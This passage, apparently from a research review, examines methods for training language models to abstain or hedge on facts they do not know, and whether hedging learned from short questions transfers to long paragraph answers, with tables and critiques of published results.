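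Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't solve this. If abstaining earned −0.9 instead of 0, the two abstentions would still be the best answers in the group, and dividing by the standard deviation would give the same advantages. Gao and colleagues found that, of the groups that could teach the model about abstaining, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common early in training. They call the result the "abstention trap". When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and a batch size of 64, it soon abstained on every question. At that point all the rewards in each group are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning.

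Their alternative, KARL, sets rewards according to whether any answer in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. This is close to the rule for known facts in *UNCLE*'s test, but KARL applies it to new answers throughout training, so the labels change as the model changes.

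The new rewards weren't enough by themselves, so Gao and colleagues added a first stage that, for half of the questions, rewards only right answers and treats wrong answers and abstentions the same. This encourages the model to look for answers before it learns when to abstain. When they used such rewards for all the questions in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining entirely. It then couldn't relearn to abstain in the second stage, because it never produced an abstention to reinforce.

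The table shows the results on Natural Questions, as percentages of all questions:

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: abstained | Llama: wrong | Qwen: right | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Rewards only for right answers | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
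| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

Training with fixed rewards sharply reduced wrong answers in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but it also reduced right answers, by almost half in Qwen. KARL left both models with more right answers and far fewer wrong ones than before training.

Whether the fixed rewards led to too much abstention depends partly on the scoring. If a wrong answer cancels out a right one, which is the standard the fixed rewards use, Llama still scores higher with KARL (26.0) than with fixed rewards (23.4). Qwen scores higher with fixed rewards (6.8) than with KARL (2.1). A user who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a right one would therefore be better off with the fixed-reward Qwen model, even though it abstains 83% of the time. Gao and colleagues prefer a reliability score that penalises heavy abstention more, and KARL scores higher on it for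 both models.

Fixed rewards also made Llama more cautious on other subjects. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, its share of right answers fell from 55.8% to 39.0%, while with KARL it rose slightly to 57.7%. Gao and colleagues didn't test long factual answers, and they note that rewards with only three outcomes are less suited to such answers.

### Abstention training in a recent open model

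In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team instead based the labels on whether each question had a dependable answer. A language model wrote short factual questions from public texts, and each question was then reviewed. Questions about general facts or clearly dated events kept their answers. The target became "I don't know" for others, such as those asking for a product's calorie count or a current statistic with no date.

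These labels depend on the question, not on what the model knows. A question about which awards a film won has a dependable answer, so it would normally keep that answer as its label, even if the model has never learned about the awards. The reward does take some account of the model's own uncertainty. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0.25 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the model should answer if it is more than 25% sure. On unanswerable questions, abstaining earns 1 and any answer earns 0.

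The model isn't told which kind of question it has. If it thinks there is a probability q that the question has no dependable answer, and p is its chance of being right if there is one, it should answer only when:

```
p > 0.25 + q / (1 − q)
```

At q = 0.2, the threshold doubles to 50%. When q is above about 0.43, abstaining is always better. The model can therefore gain a lot by learning to recognise unanswerable questions from their wording, which is a different skill from noticing that it lacks a fact.

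On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate of the largest K2-Horizon model fell from 84.9% before reinforcement learning to 25.3% in the released version, while accuracy stayed at about 23%. The specialist model trained with abstention rewards still had a rate of 79.2%, so most of the fall didn't come directly from those rewards. The rate fell to 65.1% when the K2 Team merged that specialist with four others, and to 25.3% after the final round of SFT.

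The training also resembled the benchmark. The K2 Team used AA-Omniscience's abstention prompt to generate example answers, and some of the reinforcement-learning questions covered health, law and software engineering, which AA-Omniscience also tests. The low rate is therefore good evidence of how the model handles short questions in that style. The team's main benchmarks include long documents and long agent tasks, but none tests whether the model admits ignorance about individual facts in a long answer.

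## What training on short questions does to long answers

Yang and colleagues tested whether the habit of saying "I don't know" carries over to long answers. They gave the long-answer questions in *UNCLE* to the Llama and Mistral models they had trained on short trivia questions. That training had included no hedged paragraphs.

The table gives the long-answer scores as percentages. As before, UUR covers unknown facts, KCR covers known facts, UA covers hedges, and EA covers all facts. FA (factual accuracy) covers unhedged facts.

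| Model | UUR | KCR | UA | FA | EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 1.12 | 81.6 | 41.2 | 58.0 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on short questions | 13.4 | 73.7 | 48.4 | 56.7 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 2.16 | 78.9 | 46.7 | 52.7 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on short questions | 10.8 | 79.5 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 47.0 |

On these figures, both models hedged on more of the facts they didn't know, but neither handled noticeably more facts properly overall. Llama's other scores show why. Mistral's scores contradict one another, so its result is much less certain.

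### What Llama gained and lost

With about 615 of every 1,000 facts known to Llama, the published rates give these approximate counts for its long answers:

| Per 1,000 facts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Known, stated correctly | 502 | 453 |
| Known, hedged | 6 | 55 |
| Known, wrong or missing | 107 | 107 |
| Unknown, hedged | 4 | 52 |
| Unknown, not hedged | 381 | 333 |

Before rounding, training added about 47 hedges on unknown facts and removed about 49 correct statements of known ones. EA gives these two changes equal weight, so they almost cancel out.

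Llama seems to have hedged on nearly all the known facts it stopped stating outright, because the number it got wrong or left out didn't change. Models trained on short answers can also lose facts by writing less, as the FAITH model did when its biographies shrank to about one sentence, but that doesn't seem to have happened here.

The behaviour transferred to long answers. Llama went from about 10 hedges per 1,000 facts to about 107, although none of the training examples showed hedging inside a paragraph. But it was poor at choosing where to hedge. It hedged on 13.4% of the facts it didn't know and about 9% of those it did. In short answers, the same model hedged on 38.6% of the facts it didn't know and about 14% of those it did.

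The tradeoff was much better in short answers, where training added about 139 correct hedges per 1,000 facts and removed about 60 correct statements. In Llama's long answers, training added about a third as many correct hedges but removed four-fifths as many correct statements. Both tests cover the same facts, so the difference in topic between TriviaQA and *UNCLE* can't explain the gap.

Llama's factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 58.0% to 56.7%. If the new hedges had mainly replaced false statements, the remaining statements would have become more accurate. Instead, the scores imply that correct statements fell by about 67 per 1,000 facts, while wrong or missing ones fell by only about 29. (The loss is 67, not 49, because it includes facts that the model got right in a paragraph despite failing all five attempts in the knowledge check.) Even if all 29 had been false statements, readers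 would benefit only if a false statement did more than twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

For writing paragraphs, a prompt with ten examples in the right format worked at least as well as training on 40,000 short examples and 20,000 short preference pairs. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama ten handwritten examples in the prompt instead of training it, it hedged on 12.5% of the facts it didn't know, and 64.0% of its hedges were on unknown facts. Per 1,000 facts, that is about 48 hedges on unknown facts and 27 on known ones, compared with 52 and 55 after short training.

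### Mistral's scores don't add up

The short-trained Mistral model's long-answer scores imply that it knew about 53% of the facts. All of its other scores in the training comparison, in both formats, imply 58% or 59%. With that larger share, a KCR of 79.5% and a UUR of 10.8% would give an EA of about 51%, not the published 47.0%. At least one of the three figures must therefore be wrong, and the conclusion depends on which:

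- If EA is wrong and should be about 51%, short training gave Mistral a real gain of about four points.
- If KCR is wrong and should be about 73%, Mistral lost about as many correct statements as it gained correct hedges, much like Llama.
- If UUR is wrong and should be 1.08%, with the decimal point one place to the left, the habit didn't transfer at all. Mistral would have hedged on half as large a share of its unknown facts as before training.

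A misplaced decimal point is a simple explanation, and correcting it would bring EA to almost exactly 47.0%, but this is still a guess. Mistral's published rise from 2.16% to 10.8% is therefore weak evidence of transfer, and the nearly unchanged EA is reliable only for Llama.

### Conflicting figures for the same models

In their discussion, Yang and colleagues compare how each model treated the same fact in both formats. They give these percentages of all facts for the short-trained models:

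| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged in both formats | 40.1 | 0.6 |
| Hedged only in the short answer | 29.1 | 69.8 |
| Hedged only in the long answer | 3.4 | 0 |
| Hedged in neither | 27.4 | 29.6 |

By this count, Llama hedged on 43.5% of all facts in its long answers, while the main results imply about 11%. Rounding can't explain the gap. In the main results, out of every 1,000 facts, Llama hedged on about 52 unknown ones and failed to state about 162 known ones correctly. Even if it had hedged on all 162, the total would be only about 21%.

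Mistral's figures also conflict, unless the published UUR has a misplaced decimal point. The discussion implies that the model hedged on 0.6% of facts in long answers. The main results imply about 9% with the published UUR, or about 1% if the UUR should be 1.08%.

The figures for short answers don't match either. In the discussion, Llama hedged on 69.2% of facts and Mistral on 70.4%, but the main results imply about 24% and 33%. Even before training, the discussion has Llama hedging on 8.2% of facts in at least one format, while the main results allow for only about 3%. The two sets of figures may come from different answers or different grading, but Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference. They mention gaps between the formats in the abstract of the EMNLP version, but give no figures there that would resolve the discrepancy.

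Yang and colleagues conclude from the comparison in their discussion that Llama's habit of hedging in short answers carries over to long answers and Mistral's doesn't. That may be true, but the figures in that comparison conflict with their own results, so the conclusion needs better evidence. Both sets of figures do show that, after training on short questions, each model hedged on a much smaller share of facts in paragraphs than in short answers.

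### How far the results apply

The experiment covers only two models, with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, both old by current standards. Retraining all the weights instead of using LoRA might improve transfer to long answers, or it might make the models hedge on even more facts they would otherwise get right.

All the short examples came from TriviaQA, and the strict rule for labelling them probably explains some of the hedges on known facts. A broader mixture of short questions or a less strict labelling rule could give a different result.

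Yang and colleagues report no repeat runs. The test covers more than 20,000 facts, so chance in the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the 12-point rise in Llama's UUR. But training the same model twice on the same data can produce somewhat different models, and nobody can tell from one run how different. Llama's 0.2-point drop in EA is too small to count as a change.

There was no copy of the model trained on ordinary short answers, so some of the change could also come from the additional training itself. But practice at simply answering trivia questions seems unlikely to make hedges ten times as common.

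### Abstaining in one-sentence answers

Other studies train models to abstain in both short and "long" answers, but they don't necessarily test transfer. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) report improvements in both formats in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, but their long answers are single complete sentences, and the model abstains from the whole answer.

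They decide which questions the model should decline without using reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and a second language model groups the answers by meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the uncertainty score is:

```
semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ
```

Suppose all ten sentences name Joel Silver as the producer of *V for Vendetta*, each in different words. They form one group, so the semantic entropy is 0. If seven name Silver and three name the same wrong person, the entropy is about 0.61. When the entropy is above a chosen threshold, the training answer becomes "I don't know the answer". Otherwise, the model trains on its own usual answer.

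Tjandra and colleagues compared this with R-Tuning-U, an earlier method that treats each different wording as a separate answer. Ten different sentences naming Silver would then have an entropy of about 2.30, the highest possible value for ten responses, even though they all give the same answer.

They scored the trained models by their distance from one that answers everything correctly:

```
distance = √[(I² + (N − C)²) / (2N²)]
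```

I is the number of incorrect answers, C the number of correct answers, and N the number of questions. Lower is better, and a model that declines every question scores about 0.71. The table gives average distances on new questions from the datasets used in training:

| Answer length | Original model | Semantic entropy | R-Tuning-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few words | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.438 |
| One sentence | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.521 |

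R-Tuning-U did almost as well as semantic entropy on answers of a few words, but it made sentence-length answers much worse. So a method for choosing when to abstain can fail when answers grow only from a phrase to a sentence. Tjandra and colleagues highlight a 30.1% improvement from semantic entropy on sentences, but they measure it against R-Tuning-U. The improvement over the original model is about 4%.

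They trained and tested within each format and left paragraphs and biographies to future work. Extending the method to those would probably require scoring each claim separately, because two paragraphs about a film will rarely mean exactly the same thing, even if the model knows the film well.

### Signals of uncertainty inside a paragraph

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, did test longer answers, including biographies. Their method, SEAL, adds a special "reject" token to the model's vocabulary. When the model would have predicted a different token from the one in the example answer, SEAL moves part of the target probability to the reject token:

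```
share moved = τ · (1 − p_correct / p_highest)
```

Here p_correct is the probability the model gives the correct token, p_highest is the probability it gives its most likely token, and τ is a limit that Huang, Feng and colleagues set to 0.5. If the correct token has a probability of 10% and the most likely token has 40%, the share moved is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25), or 37.5%. The model learns to give the reject token a high probability where it lacks the knowledge to continue. An additional penalty discourages it from doing so when its prediction is correct.

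The trained model writes an answer by comparing several possible continuations and penalising those where the reject token is likely. It doesn't print the token, so the reader sees no hedge. The aim is to avoid false claims rather than to show the reader which facts the model lacks.

Llama-3-8B's biographies had a FActScore of 33.05% before fine-tuning, 24.95% after ordinary SFT, and 29.75% with SEAL. SEAL therefore avoided more than half of the drop caused by ordinary SFT, but the model was still less accurate than before fine-tuning. Without the penalty SEAL applies during writing, the score was 27.40%, so the training and the penalty each contributed about half of the improvement over ordinary SFT.

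Huang, Feng and colleagues trained separately on 10,000 short question-and-answer pairs and 2,000 long ones. They don't report how a model trained only on the short pairs performs on biographies, so their results can't show that training on short questions carries over to long answers.

They also tried a version that does admit ignorance. If the model produces the reject token, the system replaces the unfinished answer with a refusal. In a paragraph-long answer, this would also discard the facts the model knows.

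SEAL would still be suitable for a real transfer test because the reject token marks uncertainty at a particular point in an answer. Researchers could train on the short pairs alone, then check whether the token becomes likely just before false claims in a biography.

### Abstention rewards and long answers

Recent reinforcement learning studies tend to reward a model for declining a whole question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares such training with a separate selector that decides whether to show an answer. It repeats training with three different random seeds, which helps separate real effects from chance. However, it tests the models on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which both ask for short answers.

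*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to refuse questions that can't be answered as asked and to explain why. The model also refused such questions more reliably on two benchmarks that weren't part of its training. The explanation can make a refusal longer than "I don't know", but the model still doesn't have to separate known facts from unknown ones within an answer.

A change of subject alone can weaken abstention. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to answer time-sensitive questions or abstain when no valid answer existed, and found that they generalised poorly to other domains. This is another reason to keep the topics the same when testing whether abstention transfers from short answers to long ones.

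The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gives different rewards for correct, declined and wrong short answers, which leads to fewer wrong answers rather than more right ones. Another part of the training asks for long responses, such as summaries, based on a document in the prompt. A model can learn to stick to a document without learning to say when it can't recall a fact, so good summaries wouldn't show that its caution on short questions had transferred to long answers.

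*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that caution learned from short-form data carried over to long answers. In its example, however, the model refused about 30% of FActScore's biography requests rather than hedging on individual facts.

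## Why a habit learned on short questions can fail in long answers

After training on short questions, Llama hedged on unknown facts only about a third as often in paragraphs as in short answers. There are at least four possible reasons. The model may recall facts differently when it writes a paragraph. It may run out of facts it is sure of as the answer gets longer. It may have learned to choose between answering and refusing only at the start of a reply. Or the habit may depend on an instruction in the prompt. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same model, and they need different remedies.

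### Recall may differ between formats

If recall depends on the format, a model should sometimes get a fact right in a short answer but wrong in a longer one. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues built a test called SLAQ to measure this. They took 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them popular and half obscure, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write five short questions about each, plus one long question covering the same five facts. For the Punic Wars, the short questions include when the first war took place and who the famous Carthaginian general was. They gave all 3,000 short questions and 600 long ones to 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

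For nearly every model, 73–78% of the facts were either right in both formats or wrong in both. Much of this agreement came from wrong answers, as the share of facts wrong in both formats was 1–51 percentage points higher than the share right in both. At 75% agreement, a model would get 12–37% of the facts right both times and 38–63% wrong both times. Some agreement would also occur by chance. If a model got 40% of the facts right in each format, with no connection between the two, its results would still agree on 52% of them.

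The models got the remaining quarter or so right in only one format, usually the short one. This is good evidence that recall depends on how someone asks, but it comes from observing models rather than training them.

Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that several requests at once put a growing load on the model. But o3-mini may have put the easier questions first. If the later questions are harder, accuracy on the short questions should fall in the same order, but the study doesn't report short-question accuracy by position. The grader also marked missing facts as wrong, so a model that stopped early would score lower on the last facts.

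Right and wrong answers also came in runs, which Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret as momentum, meaning that a right answer makes the next one more likely to be right and errors lead to more errors. Differences between topics could produce almost the same pattern. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each fact right on half of the topics and a 20% chance on the other half, and its earlier answers have no effect on later ones. After four right answers in a row, the probability that the topic is one of the easier ones is 0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.2⁴), or 98.8%, so the fifth answer has about a 60% chance of being right.

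| Previous answers | Next fact right in SLAQ | Next fact right in the example without momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Last one wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Last four right | 57% | 60% |
| Last one right | 45% | 50% |
| Last three wrong | 24% | 26% |

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also examined which parts of four small Qwen models contributed to each answer. They switched off each attention head and feed-forward layer in turn and measured how far the model's score for the answer token fell. For each answer, they then collected the most important parts until these recovered at least 90% of the original score. When a model got a fact right in both the short and long formats, the sets of parts for the two answers overlapped slightly more (0.316 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when it got the fact right in only one (0.272).

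A simple classifier using six such measures of similarity could predict whether the model got a fact right in both formats or only one. Its accuracy on 240 facts was 78% according to the study's abstract and 76% according to the detailed results, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference inside the model may result from the wrong answer rather than cause it, since right and wrong answers contain different words. The analysis also left out facts that the model got wrong in both formats, where hedging matters most.

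That omission matters because poor recall in paragraphs can't by itself explain why Llama didn't hedge. The facts it failed to hedge on were ones it couldn't produce even when asked about each one alone. If it recalled even less in a paragraph, hedging would be more warranted there. The explanation works only if the model's estimate of its own uncertainty also differs between formats.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, provide some evidence that a habit learned on short questions can fail in long answers. They tested warning signals for made-up names, dates and other details. They scored each signal by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen made-up detail gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One simple signal is entropy, which measures how widely the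 model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, entropy had an AUC of 0.94 on short trivia answers but only 0.74 on long ones. The drop is likely because a paragraph offers many ways to word the same fact, so the model can spread its probability over many next words even when they all lead to the same fact.

Obeso and colleagues also trained detectors called linear probes, which calculate a warning score at each token:

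```
p = σ(w · h + b)
```

Here h is a list of numbers describing the model's internal state, and σ is the logistic function. Training sets only w and b and leaves the model unchanged. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUC lower than probes trained on long ones, regardless of the amount of training data. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUC lower than probes trained on short ones.

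This experiment trains a detector rather than training the model to admit ignorance. The comparison also somewhat favours long answers. Each one contains many labelled details, while a short answer contains one, so the same number of examples gives the detector much more training data.

*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports a worse result, with internal states alone doing no better than guessing at separating correct from incorrect claims in long answers. The probes trained on long answers did far better, so internal states seem to contain information about which claims are correct. But a rule learned from short answers misses part of that information, and a model's habit of saying "I don't know" may rely on a similar rule.

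### Longer answers may use up the facts a model is sure of

A model writing a short biography can limit itself to the facts it is most confident in. In a longer one, it may run out of these and use less certain ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, call this facts exhaustion. They tested it against two other explanations for errors in long answers: that early errors cause later ones, and that models become less accurate as the preceding text gets longer.

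In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people at five lengths, and every claim was checked against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google search results. The share of claims with support fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words. It fell less in descriptions of other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Early errors had little effect on the accuracy of later claims. If one claim was wrong, the next was slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the correlation was close to zero for claims further on. Zhao and colleagues also put a false detail in the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across all the text after the first sentence, precision rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

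These results seem to conflict with the runs of right and wrong answers in SLAQ. Zhao and colleagues calculated the correlation relative to each biography's own error rate, which removes the difference between famous and obscure people, and found that very little correlation remained. This supports the view that the runs in SLAQ come mainly from some topics being easier than others, although the results could also differ because GPT-4o is a much stronger model than those in SLAQ.

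The amount of preceding text also had almost no effect on precision. GPT-4o wrote a 200-word section on each person's career after a section on their early life. When the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision in the career section fell from 92.50% to 92.26%.

Zhao and colleagues tested facts exhaustion by comparing 400 words on one topic with 400 words split equally between two. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each reply covered one topic and 88.3% when it covered both. Across all three pairs of topics, the gains were between 2.25 and 2.86 points. Since the total length was the same, the errors seem to depend on how much the model has to write about each topic.

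This controlled experiment used prompts without any training, mainly on one model. It is good evidence about why open-ended answers get less accurate as they grow. But facts exhaustion can't explain the gap in *UNCLE*, because Llama had to cover the same facts in both formats and couldn't pick easier ones. It should matter more for open-ended requests, where a model that keeps writing reaches more facts it should hedge on.

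### The decision to hedge may come at a different point

A model's reply to a short question becomes either an answer or a refusal within its first few words. In the short training data that Yang and colleagues used, every reply was entirely one or the other, and their example of a refusal begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". A paragraph about *V for Vendetta* can have the same opening whether or not the model has learned about the film's awards. Any hedge about the awards has to come later, after confident sentences about the running time and the producer, and the model may never have learned to hedge at that point.

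This is a hypothesis, but the DPO loss gives some reason to take it seriously. The loss uses the log probability of each whole reply, which is a sum over its tokens:

```
log πθ(y|x) = Σ log πθ(token t | x, all tokens before t)
```

Suppose that after SFT, a model starts its reply to a question it can't answer with "This", the first word of its refusal, 2% of the time. If it then completes the refusal 95% of the time, the probability of a full refusal is 0.02 × 0.95, or 1.9%. Completing every refusal it starts would raise that only to 2%. To make refusals common, DPO therefore has to make the model start with "This" more often.

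When a model is fine-tuned on short question-answer pairs, the training loss has no term for the probability of starting a hedge after three confident sentences. The training can change that probability only indirectly, through the weights the model uses for both short and long answers.

Two studies of DPO on ordinary preferences between chatbot replies offer indirect support. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three models before and after DPO. Training had changed the models' predictions most near the start of a reply and progressively less further on, even though the loss gives every token equal weight. Later tokens are easier to predict from the text before them, which leaves less for training to change.

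Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, ran a training experiment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on complete replies and on replies cut short, and had GPT-4o compare the resulting models' answers with those of a standard baseline model:

| Part of each reply used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 21.5% |
| All | 24.9% |
| First 50% | 25.2% |
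| First 40% | 24.9% |
| First 33% | 23.5% |
| First 25% | 21.1% |

The first 40% of each reply was enough for the full benefit, but the first quarter gave none. Neither study involved admissions of ignorance or showed that a habit learned at the start of a reply can't spread to later sentences.

If the hypothesis is right, a model trained on short answers should tend either to refuse a long request outright or to write the whole paragraph confidently. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* reports such refusals for biography requests, which fits this prediction, although the training also included long answers.

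Llama's hedges in *UNCLE* might fit too. It hedged on 13.4% of its unknown facts and about 9% of its known ones. Llama could have produced those rates by refusing roughly one paragraph in ten, mostly about obscure subjects, because the grader would mark every fact in a refused paragraph as uncertain. It could equally have produced them by hedging here and there across many paragraphs. Yang and colleagues don't report complete refusals separately, but anyone with the answers could count them.

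A more direct test would give the model trained on short questions the beginning of a paragraph, stopping where an unknown fact belongs, and compare how likely it is to start a hedge there with how likely it is to open a reply with the same hedge. A second test would move the unknown fact from last to first in the request and check whether the model hedges on it more often. None of these studies ran either test.

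Some of Obeso and colleagues' detectors adjusted the model's weights as well as reading its internal state. These detectors learned from labels throughout long answers, including the middle of paragraphs. The researchers noticed that some versions admitted uncertainty more often in their own writing, but they only gave examples of this side effect and did not measure it.

### The habit may depend on an instruction

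A model may also learn to admit ignorance only when the prompt includes an instruction to do so. In that case, removing the instruction should stop the admissions even in short answers.

In *Enhancing Reliability*, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on prompts, half of which told it to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed this instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had not learned to refuse without the instruction, even though half of its training prompts lacked it.

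The training method may be part of the reason. If the model almost never refused without the instruction, that half of the data had almost no refusals to reinforce. Gao and colleagues had the same problem with KARL.

This training experiment changes the suspected cause directly, but Wang and colleagues describe it only briefly and don't identify the model or the test questions. As with K2-Horizon, a model can recognise some unanswerable questions by their wording, so the result may not apply to facts the model hasn't learned. The test also didn't compare short answers with long ones.

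A missing instruction can't by itself explain the gap in *UNCLE*, because Yang and colleagues told the models to express uncertainty in both formats. But the short-trained Llama model was fine-tuned only on trivia questions, which look quite different from a request to introduce a film in a paragraph. It may have learned to refuse in response to trivia questions in particular, which would weaken the habit on other requests even when the prompt includes the instruction.

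### How to tell the causes apart

A developer can separate most of these causes by asking for the same facts in three ways. For *V for Vendetta*, the developer asks the six questions in separate conversations, asks for all six answers as a numbered list, and asks for a paragraph that covers them. Repeating all of this without the instruction to express uncertainty brings the total to 16 replies per film.

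The developer should test the model both before and after training it on short questions, since the training can't have caused a difference that already existed. The developer should also randomize the order of the facts in the list and the paragraph, so that hard questions don't always come last, and decide before training which facts count as known, then keep those labels.

| Possible cause | What the comparison should show |
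|---|---|
| Recall differs by format | The model states facts correctly one at a time but gets some of them wrong in the paragraph, even before training |
| The model runs out of facts it is sure of | Little difference between formats, because the facts are fixed |
| The model decides only at the start of a reply | It hedges on unknown facts in single answers, but rarely in the list or the paragraph |
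| The model decides only at the start of an answer to each question | It hedges almost as often in the list as in single answers, but much less in the paragraph |
| The habit depends on the instruction | Hedging falls without the instruction in all three formats |

The list is useful because it puts all six facts in one reply, as a paragraph does, but lets the model begin each item with "I don't know", as it can in a short answer. If the model hedges well in the list, the number of facts in one reply can't be the main problem. If it hedges badly in both the list and the paragraph, the cause could be the fact's position in the reply or a weaker signal of uncertainty when the model handles several facts at once. Moving an unknown fact to the top of the list would help to separate these two causes.

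To test for facts exhaustion, the developer also needs to compare answers in which the model chooses the facts, such as a 100-word and a 500-word introduction to the same film. If a larger share of the claims in the longer introduction is wrong, the model is probably adding facts it recalls less reliably.

The test doesn't have to be large. For Llama-3-8B, about 39% of the facts in *UNCLE* were unknown. At a similar rate, 87 films with six facts each would give roughly 200 unknown facts and require about 1,400 replies. If hedging fell from 40% in single answers to 15% in paragraphs, the margin of error on that 25-point difference would be about 8 points, assuming the facts are independent.

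The developer could also use the results to decide what to change. If the instruction helps, the developer can put it in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), as Wang and colleagues recommend. If the model hedges in lists but not in paragraphs, it could write a list first and then turn it into prose, or the developer could train it on paragraphs that contain hedges. If the model gets facts wrong only in paragraphs, labels from single questions will mark those facts as known, and training on those labels will discourage hedges that readers need. The developer would then have to test the model's recall in paragraphs too.

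## Training on long answers and its effect on both formats

Training a model only on short questions gives it no examples of hedging in the middle of a paragraph. Developers can provide such examples by training it on paragraphs that state the facts the model gets right and hedge about the rest. In *LoGU*, Yang and colleagues developed a method for producing these paragraphs, and they later used the method for the long-answer training in *UNCLE*.

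### How to make a hedged paragraph

The process starts with text that the model wrote itself. Suppose Mistral-7B produces this:

> V for Vendetta is an English-language film that runs for 132 minutes. Joel Silver produced it, and Owen Paterson was the production designer. Ridley Scott directed it. It came out in 1999, is set in Paris and won the Academy Award for Best Picture.

GPT-4o splits the paragraph into eight claims and checks each one against retrieved passages. The first four claims are true and the last four are false. GPT-4o then rewrites some claims as hedges and assembles two new paragraphs:

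| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Preferred | V for Vendetta is an English-language film that runs for 132 minutes. Joel Silver produced it, and Owen Paterson was the production designer. I am not sure which awards it won. |
| Rejected | Ridley Scott directed V for Vendetta, which came out in 1999, is set in Paris and won the Academy Award for Best Picture. I am not sure who produced it. |

The preferred paragraph keeps the true claims and hedges about a false one. The rejected paragraph keeps the false claims and hedges about something the model got right. Yang and colleagues set the number of hedges with a ratio, α:

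```
hedges in preferred answer = min( α/(1−α) × true claims, false claims )
hedges in rejected answer  = min( α/(1−α) × false claims, true claims )
```

They used α = 0.2, so α/(1−α) is 0.25. Four true claims therefore allow one hedge, which is 20% of the five statements in the preferred paragraph. The paragraph omits the other three false claims.

SFT uses only the preferred paragraphs. DPO uses all three versions, ranked from preferred to original to rejected, which gives three pairs per prompt.

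The limit on hedges keeps the text readable. In a human evaluation, people found answers from a model trained with 20% hedges the most helpful, and helpfulness dropped noticeably at 60%. But the limit also means that some of the training rewards leaving out wrong claims instead of hedging them. Mistral's original biographies contain about 18 correct and 28 wrong claims on average, so the formula allows four or five hedges, and more than 20 wrong claims are left out. On LongFact prompts, which supply about three-quarters of the SFT examples, Mistral makes only about five wrong claims per answer, so all of them can usually be turned into hedges.

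The trained Mistral model did both. These are average claims per answer in the *LoGU* tests:

| Prompts | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | Hedged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 | 12.3 | 27.9 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact | 28.4 | 21.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHallu (subjects from real chats) | 20.8 | 18.9 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

In biographies, training removed about 21 wrong claims but added only about six hedges, so at least 15 wrong claims disappeared without a hedge to replace them. On LongFact, where Mistral was already fairly accurate, training removed 6.6 correct claims and only 2.5 wrong ones.

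Some of the hedges are poor. In one published training pair, the preferred answer says it isn't clear whether Leibniz contributed significantly to physics and diplomacy, although he did. Other hedges present a fact as unsettled instead of expressing the model's own uncertainty. In a published case study, the trained model writes that the identity of Aegon the Conqueror's parents "remains uncertain", but George R. R. Martin's books name them. That sentence counts as a successful hedge, even though it could easily mislead a reader.

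### Why SFT comes before DPO

SFT teaches the model to hedge, which it seldom does before training. DPO alone may not, because it can widen the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers largely by making the rejected answer's false claims less likely. The model may then make fewer errors without learning to hedge well.

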